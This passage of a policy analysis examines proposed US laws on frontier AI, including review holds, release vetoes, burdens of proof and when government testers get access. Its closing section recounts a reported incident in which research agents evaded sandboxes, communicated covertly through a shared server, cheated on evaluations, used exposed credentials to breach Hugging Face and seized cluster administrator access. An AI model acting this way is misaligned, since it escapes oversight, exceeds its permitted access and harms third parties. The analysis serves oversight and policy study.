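But the growth was mostly in what companies must disclose and to whom, and none of the reported November changes would make a developer seek approval for a release. A large developer could not operate a frontier model without filing its ownership and contact details and paying a fee, but this registry is not a licence, because the bill gives officials no stated power to reject a complete filing. Legislators also made the changes while negotiating over a draft, which is different from an agency stretching a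 power it already has.

An agency could interpret this power broadly. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this doesn't require the disaster itself to be imminent. A commerce secretary could therefore argue that any sufficiently dangerous model poses an imminent catastrophic risk on the day it is finished. The bill also allows orders to make release conditional on particular safeguards. A court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but it could not block a provisional order during its first weeks, with narrow exceptions for constitutional claims.

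The bill also contains an unusual protection against informal licensing. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. This would prevent some of what officials improvised over the summer. But it might not have stopped the directive on Fable 5, because the Commerce Department used export controls and never gave a detailed reason. An official could avoid section 8 by citing foreign access instead of catastrophic risk.

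## How would a notice-and-hold period work?

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would impose a hold period while the NSA examined a new model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer had wanted compulsory review since the day Trump signed the executive order. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he complained that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". According to MeriTalk, he also thinks that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

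Like the FRONTIER Act, his bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. A new version would still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier-model rules in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

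### What triggers notice

A developer has to know in advance whether the law applies to its model. The simplest threshold is based on a figure the developer already has, such as the number of operations used in training, as in the FRONTIER Act. But training compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, so a compute threshold would cover some harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained with little compute.

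The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that would allow shutdown orders, sets its thresholds in money instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that training the system must cost more than $100 million in computing, and that an operator offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The earnings requirement might suit a power to shut down a system already in use, but it would not work for a hold, because a new model has earned nothing before its release.

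The executive order uses tested capability, which is closest to what officials worry about, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law requires a test. The law firm Haug Partners expects that developers and government reviewers may disagree about which models qualify. Such disagreement matters little while review is voluntary, but under a compulsory system a developer that wrongly assumed its model was exempt would break the law.

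Commerce could avoid some of these problems by using training compute to decide who must give notice and then having the NSA run a quick capability test. If the model showed no dangerous capabilities, the NSA could end the hold within days.

The Act would also apply when a developer deploys a model after "substantial modifications". In September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described a broader version, which called for reviews before "new versions" came out. The regulations would have to define "substantial". A definition based only on changes to the model weights would miss ways to make a model more capable without retraining, such as letting it run code or giving it longer to work on a problem. But if every change counted, customers would wait a month for a small fix. The regulations could exempt changes that only correct errors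 or strengthen safeguards, and require the developer to test the rest for new dangerous skills.

Governments would also have to define what counts as a release. OpenAI, for example, gave selected customers GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before everyone else. If a preview like this counts as a release, the hold has to end before the first customer gets access. If it doesn't, the developer can run the preview while the NSA is still testing, which saves time but gives outside companies an unreviewed model.

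### What the developer hands over, and when the clock starts

Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This scope is broader than that of the executive order, which covers only cyber capabilities.

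With only 30 days, the NSA would need information about the developer's testing and deployment plans nearly as much as the model itself. If reviewers knew which tests the developer had already run, they could spend their time on the gaps. They could also learn from the deployment plans which safeguards customers would face. New Jersey 101.5 describes the NSA's access as "full", but the regulations would still have to specify whether that includes a version without safeguards and whether the NSA works on the developer's servers or gets its own copy of the weights.

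The 30 days could start when the developer submits this material or when the NSA accepts it as complete, and news reports on the bill do not specify which. The difference can be large. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, starts counting days only when it accepts a notice. Companies usually send a draft first and answer questions about it, so weeks can pass before the count begins.

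Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and the NSA cannot finish testing a model that keeps changing. But if every adjustment restarted the hold, a developer that fixed a flaw the NSA had found would have to wait longer than one that left it alone. The law could require the developer to freeze the model's capabilities at the start of the hold while still allowing improvements to the safeguards. Reviewers could first test the model without safeguards for dangerous capabilities, then attack the finished safeguards in the last week or two.

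### How a short deadline grows

American merger review shows how much a 30-day limit depends on the rules around it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then generally wait 30 days. Most mergers go ahead after that. If either agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the waiting period until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. Gathering the material can take months. The companies also commonly sign agreements giving the agency more time, because they would rather wait than face a lawsuit. A serious investigation can therefore take around a year, even though the law appears to allow only two 30-day periods.

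The U.S. committee that reviews foreign investment has firmer time limits, but companies find ways around them too. The committee has 45 days for a first review, which Congress lengthened from 30 in 2018, and 45 more for an investigation, with 15 extra days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. If time is running out, the companies can withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the review. In September 2024, the committee let Nippon Steel refile its bid for U.S. Steel. It sent the case to President Biden in December, and he blocked the deal in January 2025, more than a year after the companies announced it.

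The American AI Security Act allows a single 30-day extension, so a review could legally last no more than 60 days. This limit is better than merger law's because the NSA could not pause the review period by asking for more documents. But a developer free to launch on day 61 might still agree to wait if officials asked for another month, especially after the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter. Congress could make such requests less common by requiring the NSA to give written reasons for any extension and to report to Congress every wait beyond the legal limit, including those the developer agreed to.

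The larger gap is that deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and that work has no obvious time limit. Suppose the NSA reports on day 30 that a developer should retrain its model to remove knowledge about pathogens, and this takes three months. The model is then four months late, although the NSA met its deadline. If the NSA were running out of time, it would also have a reason to issue a vague recommendation on the last day, since missing the deadline would free the developer to launch. The Act would work better if each recommendation had to address a specific test result, and if the NSA had perhaps 10 days to check the developer's fix.

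A hold should also be able to end early. Merger law lets the agencies clear a harmless deal before the 30 days are up, but because early clearance is optional, they were able to suspend it from February 2021 until 2025. A law on AI models could instead require the NSA to end the hold once it had completed its tests and found nothing to recommend.

### OpenAI's 2026 releases under a hold

OpenAI released record-setting models on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September 2026, a span of 210 days. Five separate 30-day holds would fill 150 of those days, or about 71%, which makes the Act look close to a freeze on new models.

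This calculation exaggerates the effect, because OpenAI could build its next model while the NSA examined the last one. If OpenAI had finished each model on its actual release date and then started a 30-day hold, each release would have come 30 days later, on 7 March, 4 April, 23 May, 8 August and 3 October. The delays would have accumulated to 150 days only if OpenAI had stopped work on the next model during every hold, which would have pushed the September model to 31 January 2027.

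Even this assumes that OpenAI would submit nothing until it was ready to launch. It could instead submit a nearly finished model and complete its own tests while the NSA worked. Charnock and colleagues found that some developers already give outside testers about four weeks. The table shows the total extra wait for all five models, depending on how early the NSA gets them. It assumes that early submission does not restart the clock.

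| When the NSA gets each model | Releases with a hold | Extra delay per model, 30-day hold | Total, 30-day holds | Total if the NSA extends every hold to 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the planned launch date | 5 | 30 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| One week before | 5 | 23 days | 115 days | 265 days |
| Four weeks before | 5 | 2 days | 10 days | 160 days |
| Four weeks before, with two releases exempt as minor updates | 3 | 2 days | 6 days | 96 days |

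Early submission makes the biggest difference. A 30-day hold would barely affect a developer that already gives testers four weeks, but one that gives them a few days would have to change its schedule. The exemption in the last row is generous, because all five models set records and the NSA would most want to test record-setting models. In practice, an exemption would mainly help with the smaller updates that developers release between major models.

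Developers would find it much harder to plan around extensions. If the NSA extended every review, even a developer that submitted its models four weeks early would launch each one 32 days late. Limiting extensions to models with a specific worrying test result would therefore save most developers more time than shortening the basic hold by a week.

The length of the hold was also bargained over before Trump signed the executive order. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that some people in the industry wanted as few as 14 days, instead of the 90 in the abandoned draft. With a 14-day hold, a developer that submitted its model two weeks before its planned launch would lose no time. A 90-day hold would have been longer than any gap between OpenAI's five releases, the longest of which was 77 days. If OpenAI had submitted each model only when it was ready to launch,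 it would have finished the next one before the hold on the previous one ended.

Haug Partners points out that the order's 30 days may be both too long for a competitive market and too short for adequate testing. In a month, the NSA can run a prepared set of tests and spend some time attacking the safeguards, but someone may still bypass the safeguards within days of the launch, as happened with Fable 5.

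### What happens when the government misses the deadline

Under the Act, the developer can release the model if the review is late. This default matters more than the length of the hold. Everyone can plan around a fixed length, but an overloaded agency will miss some deadlines, and the default then determines whether the developer can release the model.

Suppose five developers each released models at OpenAI's pace, so that the NSA received 25 models in 210 days, and the NSA had one team that needed 30 days to review each model. The team would finish seven reviews in that time. Under the Act's default, the developers could release the other 18 models without a complete review, whereas under a licence all 18 would have to wait. The team would need another 540 days to review them, even if no new models arrived. Doubling the hold to 60 days would hardly help in either case, because the team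 would still finish only about one model a month. Four teams could keep up with all 25 if the models arrived at regular intervals.

Letting developers go ahead gives the NSA a strong reason to hire those teams and to start with the most worrying models. It also protects developers from an agency that Congress has underfunded or that wants to delay a company without giving a reason. But a developer could exploit the default by submitting its model in a busy month or answering questions slowly. The usual remedy is to stop the clock while the agency waits for answers, but in merger review this can turn 30 days into many months. A narrower rule would stop the clock only while the developer had not provided something listed in the regulations.

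Congress could also allow the release without treating the missed deadline as approval. In merger law, companies can close their deal when the waiting period ends, but the government can still sue to undo it. A similar rule for AI would let the NSA finish its tests after the launch and let another official restrict the model if the results were bad. The AI Kill Switch Act is similar, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident, so a bad test result alone would not be enough.

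AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a stricter approach, a now-defunct Senate bill from December 2024 that would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department and prohibited the deployment of risky models. If the office is slow, a flat prohibition protects the public better, as long as developers must wait for its answer. However, staffing problems at the office would then delay releases across the industry.

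### Models that anyone can download

Letting a developer release a model because the government missed its review deadline is a tolerable risk when the model runs on the developer's servers. If the NSA finds a serious danger two weeks later, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off, and the public will have been exposed for two weeks. Neither remedy works once the developer has published the weights.

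Open weights also limit what the NSA could usefully recommend. Many safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers, and anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. They can often remove the model's learned refusals too, with some further training. Reviewers would therefore have to judge an open model mainly by what it can do without safeguards. If they found a danger, the developer could retrain the model, publish a weaker one or offer it only through its own servers.

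This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of release differently. If the NSA missed its deadline, a developer could be allowed to offer the model from its servers but not yet to publish the weights. The NSA would then have another month or two to finish, and could learn from how people were using the hosted version. This would still burden open developers, some of which are small companies or universities that cannot afford to serve a model to the public. If the ban on publication had no end date, it would amount to a licensing requirement.

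An American hold would also do little about foreign models. Z.ai did not need American permission to publish GLM-5.2, and Americans could download it. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies and criminals could still use the models. Holding back an American open model no more capable than one already available would delay its developer without making anyone much safer. The longer hold makes more sense for models that are clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download. Even then, its main benefit might be giving defenders time to repair their systems, and they could use that time only if the NSA told them what it had found.

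## Who could refuse a release, and on what test?

A hold period ends even if the government dislikes what it finds. To refuse a release, an official or a judge has to decide that the model is too dangerous, and the law has to define "too dangerous" and assign the burden of proof. Five American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would create a power to refuse releases, or something close to it. They could easily lead to different decisions on the same test result.

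### The proposals

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could act if a developer had not completed its required reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the company, or got too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with the model's safeguards on.

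The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Most of these powers apply after a release, so much of what Anthropic describes as a power to "block or deter" is deterrence. The framework has no approval step, and the test of catastrophic harm applies to models "as deployed", so a developer might launch a dangerous model and only then lose the right to launch the next one.

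Anthropic also offers options for limiting the agency, which could be required to sue for every remedy, or to rely only on the reports and never on its own view of the risk. In October the company's staff showed lawmakers a draft bill that includes some of these limits. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

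An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June proposals, but as reported it is narrower. The risk must now be "imminent" rather than "significant", and automated research is no longer a ground for action. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary order an emergency suspension without first asking a judge.

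Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. But the bill would not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that complied could still release a model that failed every one.

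The bill also leaves "participate" undefined and gives the department no deadline for finishing a test. A secretary could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is over, which would let the department hold a release indefinitely. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight as such, but that the fines make it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow. The bill itself would require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing.

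Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent part of 2026 negotiating a different design. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that developers would owe a "duty of care", a legal duty to guard against catastrophic risks, and that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block models it deemed unsafe. CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* adds that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company's precautions were reasonable and send government auditors to test its products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that no bill text was public and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

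In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create an emergency authority over dangerous models.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate at all, renewed every 10 years. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Chartered companies would still need federal approval for each high-risk system. The framework would also put union representatives on company boards and stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, so some members of Congress who favour safety testing might still oppose it.

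| Proposal | Who decides | Covered models | Legal standard | Who must prove it | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A federal agency, or a court at its request | Above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, from a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | The agency, from the developer's and evaluator's reports | Fast-track court review | Fines that rise with global revenue; a ban on further models |
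| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department runs the programme; the ban is automatic | Above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Participation in testing; no safety standard | The government, if it alleges non-compliance | No special route | At least $1 million a day |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government | The most capable models | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe; a power to block "unsafe" models | The developer, for its precautions | Federal court | Under negotiation |
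| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | Dangerous models | An emergency | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Congress or a charter authority for the company; federal approval for the system | High-risk systems | Demonstrated safety | The developer | Awaits bill text | Civil penalties; shutdown by inspectors |

### What the standards mean

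A law could let the government refuse a model that poses an "unacceptable risk". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so officials could refuse a model because of a small chance of an enormous disaster. Anthropic's "significant risk of catastrophic harm" is a version of this standard. But people disagree about which risks are acceptable, and the phrase "unacceptable risk" alone doesn't specify them.

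A standard of "serious and immediate danger" is much harder to meet, because the harm must be both serious and about to happen. Legislators tend to use such wording for emergency powers. Anthropic's October draft uses a similar standard, imminent risk. Officials have less room to stretch a standard like this, but they may have to wait while a slower danger develops.

Jayapal's framework would require a developer to show that its model was safe enough to release. The government would not need to find anything wrong with the model to refuse the release.

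### One finding, three decisions

Suppose testers ask 40 volunteers with no training in biology to each write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Twenty use only the internet, and two of them write a plan that experts judge workable. The other 20 also use a new model with its safeguards off, and five succeed. The developer intends to release the model with a filter that blocks such questions, but the testers get past it twice in a week.

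The result is worrying, but the evidence is weak. If the model gave no help and seven of the 40 volunteers were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least five of those seven in the model's group about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from a slight drop in the success rate with the model to a rise of about 38 percentage points.

Under an "unacceptable risk" test, the decision would depend heavily on who made it, because two officials could apply the test honestly and disagree. One might refuse the release because even a modest chance that the model would give real help is too much when the harm could be an epidemic. The other might approve it because a written plan is still far from an actual virus and the filter would stop most people.

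Anthropic's option of tying the agency to the reports would let these officials act only if the developer or its evaluator had called the risk significant. The judgement would then rest largely with an evaluator that the company might have chosen. Anthropic recognises that companies could look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random in high-stakes cases.

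Under a test of "serious and immediate danger", the release would almost certainly go ahead. The testers know of nobody planning an attack, and someone with a workable plan would still need months of laboratory work. Even if 15 of the 20 volunteers had succeeded, a judge might hesitate to call the danger immediate. The test suits models that are already causing harm, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

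The AI Kill Switch Act is designed for that kind of event. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers such as a model sabotaging a shutdown order, or unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the volunteers' results could not trigger an order.

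A government that required proof of safety would refuse the release, because the developer could not rule out a large effect. The developer would then have to pay for a bigger trial. It would need about 100 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. Even then, it could show only that the effect was probably small, since no trial can prove that a model helps no one. Regulators would have to decide how much help was tolerable, and developers would need to know that limit before designing the trial.

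The Senate negotiators' duty of care would be easier for the developer to meet. The developer would have to prove that it had behaved reasonably, which it might do by repairing the two gaps in the filter and monitoring customers for suspicious requests. A court could accept this without anyone knowing how much the model helped. The developer's argument would be much weaker if the model's weights were published.

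When the evidence is this limited, the burden of proof matters more than the wording of the standard. The developer can release the model if Commerce must convince a judge, but not if the developer must convince an agency with the same evidence. Better tests would make the burden of proof matter less, but testers will often have small samples and little time.

It also matters who has to go to court. If the government needs a court order to block a release, customers may already be using the model before the court rules. If the government can refuse a release and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market during the case. A company that expects to finish a better model within a few months might drop a lawsuit it would have won. The Senate negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have on its own.

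### The case for a veto

A veto is most useful against harms that nobody can undo. A court can make a company pay for damaged property, but it cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic or retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer should not be free to impose such a risk on everyone else, especially when it will keep most of the profit if nothing goes wrong.

Refusing a release can make sense even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose holding back a model for three months would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, and the model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. Refusal is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. But it may not lower the chance if attackers can already use a similar model.

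Competition is the other main reason. A developer that holds back a doubtful model loses customers to any rival that launches, and if it does so repeatedly, it may become unable to afford to develop frontier models. A rule that applies to every developer removes much of this disadvantage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Any of their companies could have slowed down alone, but would have risked falling behind the others.

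Lighter rules do not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that capabilities are now improving too quickly for transparency to be enough, although the company supported the state laws that require it. A published warning may even leave a cautious developer worse off if its rivals ignore their own warnings. A government with a veto would not have to refuse many models to change how developers behave, because companies would have a strong reason to fix any problem that could stop a launch.

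### The case against

The government would need a reliable way to tell which models are too dangerous, and nobody has one yet. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out this problem with OpenAI's blueprint. The problem is worse for a veto, because a bad measurement would keep a product off the market instead of just producing a misleading report. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" and says policymakers could start with lighter powers.

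Experts have not agreed how much help with a weapon is too much for an AI model to give, or how to measure that help consistently, whereas an aircraft regulator can compare the load on a wing with the load that would break it. Two teams could test the same AI model and disagree, and officials could treat two equally capable models differently. Anthropic's framework would require equal treatment for equally capable models, but an agency cannot provide that without a way to compare them.

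Officials would also have a reason to be too cautious. They can expect hearings and bad press if they approve a model that later helps an attacker, but if they refuse one that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, the hospitals may never know. Economists have long made the same complaint about drug regulators. Even without refusing a release, a nervous official could delay it by repeatedly asking for more tests, as the Energy Department could under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Officials could also be too lenient, since it takes some courage to refuse a launch by one of the country's most valuable companies.

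Other critics worry that the rules would cover too much. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill that would make developers install a "kill switch" under their own control. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build one into "drug prescription analysis". This objection is fair against Jayapal's framework, which does not define "AI company", but weak against Anthropic's, whose thresholds would cover only a few very large developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between them. It sets no minimum company size, so it could reach universities and small firms as computing gets cheaper.

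The lack of a good measure is a serious problem for a law that requires proof of safety before each launch, because nearly every decision would depend on a measurement that experts dispute. It matters much less for an emergency power that a judge can use only on strong evidence. But a judge could not have used that power to stop the model in the example, and if the model really did raise the success rate by 38 points, its release would have been dangerous.

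### Where the bills stand

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the five proposals, and only the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal had become a formal bill. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026. The bill's ideas may outlast it, because a draft of broad AI legislation from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a testing programme with the same section headings.

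Senate negotiators came closest to a bipartisan release power, but Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that they could not agree on how far it should go. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. That was before Trahan outlined her revised bill.

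When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control the committees that decide which bills get a hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. Under her October framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and models with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. The framework leaves open whether the government could refuse a release. An aide told Roll Call that later discussions would determine enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

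Democrats have also not agreed on who should write the law. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. A special committee on AI could avoid this, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee on AI. He won re-election as Democratic leader on 1 December against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed one.

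The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign a law like the one the Senate was negotiating. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would usually need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

This makes an emergency power more likely than a charter system. Republicans have already backed the SAFE AI Act outline, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, all of which include emergency powers. Supporters could start looking for votes in the cross-party House caucus on AI safety, which formed in November with more than two dozen members. They could also try to attach a release power to the annual defence bill, which presidents seldom veto. Members of both parties tried to do this with limits on chip exports in late 2026.

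The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. Committee chairs could subpoena the unpublished White House framework and the Commerce Department's records on Fable 5. Those records might show what evidence officials relied on when they restricted a model, and whether that evidence would have met any standard now under discussion.

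## Should access begin at training, at internal use or at public release?

Under most of the American proposals, access would begin when a developer is about to offer a model to customers. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months. A law could instead give government testers access when the developer starts using the model internally, or during training.

### What a tester could see

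During training, developers regularly save copies of the model weights, called checkpoints. A tester with access at this stage could run the same test on a series of checkpoints and watch a skill or a bad habit develop. If access begins at internal use or public release, the tester sees a model closer to the finished product but learns less about how it developed.

| Starting point | What a tester could examine | What the tester could not yet judge, or would see too late |
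|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans for computing power and data; checkpoints; logs of what the model did in practice tasks | How the finished model will behave, or how well its safeguards will work |
| Internal use | A working model, the company systems it can reach, which staff can use it without safeguards, and what the monitoring catches | The filters that customers will face |
| Public release | The release candidate with its safeguards on, and a version with them off | Anything the model did inside the company beforehand |

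Public release is the easiest of the three stages for a law to use as a starting point. It happens publicly on a known date, and it is when customers first depend on the model. An official can check whether a company complied by comparing the launch date with the test records. Training and internal use leave no public trace, so the government would have to send inspectors or rely on companies to declare them.

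But several dangers arise before public release. A thief can copy the model weights as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse an internal version that lacks the filters customers get. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software, can do damage during the company's own tests. A developer can also use a model to help build its successor, and a hold period wouldn't prevent this because the developer's researchers could keep using the model.

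METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 to study how models are used in research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty.

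Some of that acceleration was visible only to people with access to unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Still, Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, that somebody who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos.

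### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The trouble began in training. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them apart from each other and, for many tasks, off the internet. The sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there for other agents, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May an agent had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

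An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that agents were using the server to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

In one of these, ExploitGym, agents try to break into software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its customers get. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on them began looking for the answers elsewhere, and by 8 July they had rebuilt the message board. On 10 July one of them shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

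OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

A test before release would not have caught this, because nobody planned to release Internal Model 1. The White House was reviewing OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 at the time. The limited preview opened the day agents gained administrator access to the package server, and the broad launch came the day after the agents rebuilt the message board. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, later copied some private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. Testing Sol might therefore have hinted at the behaviour, but it would not have revealed what Internal Model 1 was already doing.

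Access at internal use might also have come too late. If "internal use" means using a model for the company's business, a research model still in training and evaluation doesn't qualify.

Access during training offered the best chance of catching the problem. OpenAI later found that serious cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. A tester who compared checkpoints might have seen the rise, but OpenAI measured it with monitoring that it had improved with hindsight. Its own staff had full access in May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. An outsider who had to report to somebody other than OpenAI's managers might have taken what the internal team saw more seriously, but only if told about it.

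OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These dates exclude the warning signs in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. With a legal right of access, investigators could have chosen the dates themselves.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered it?

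Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. Their announcement cited the breach as an example of the risks, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026). But Lieu's posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

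Under the draft, a company would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a proportionate response. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

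Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover an incident like this one, since OpenAI did not offer the model to third parties and the breach began in a test. The draft might still cover an unreleased model. OpenAI very probably meets the bill's revenue test through the models it sells, and a model could meet the separate computing-cost test even if nobody outside the company could use it. OpenAI gives no cost for Internal Model 1 but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

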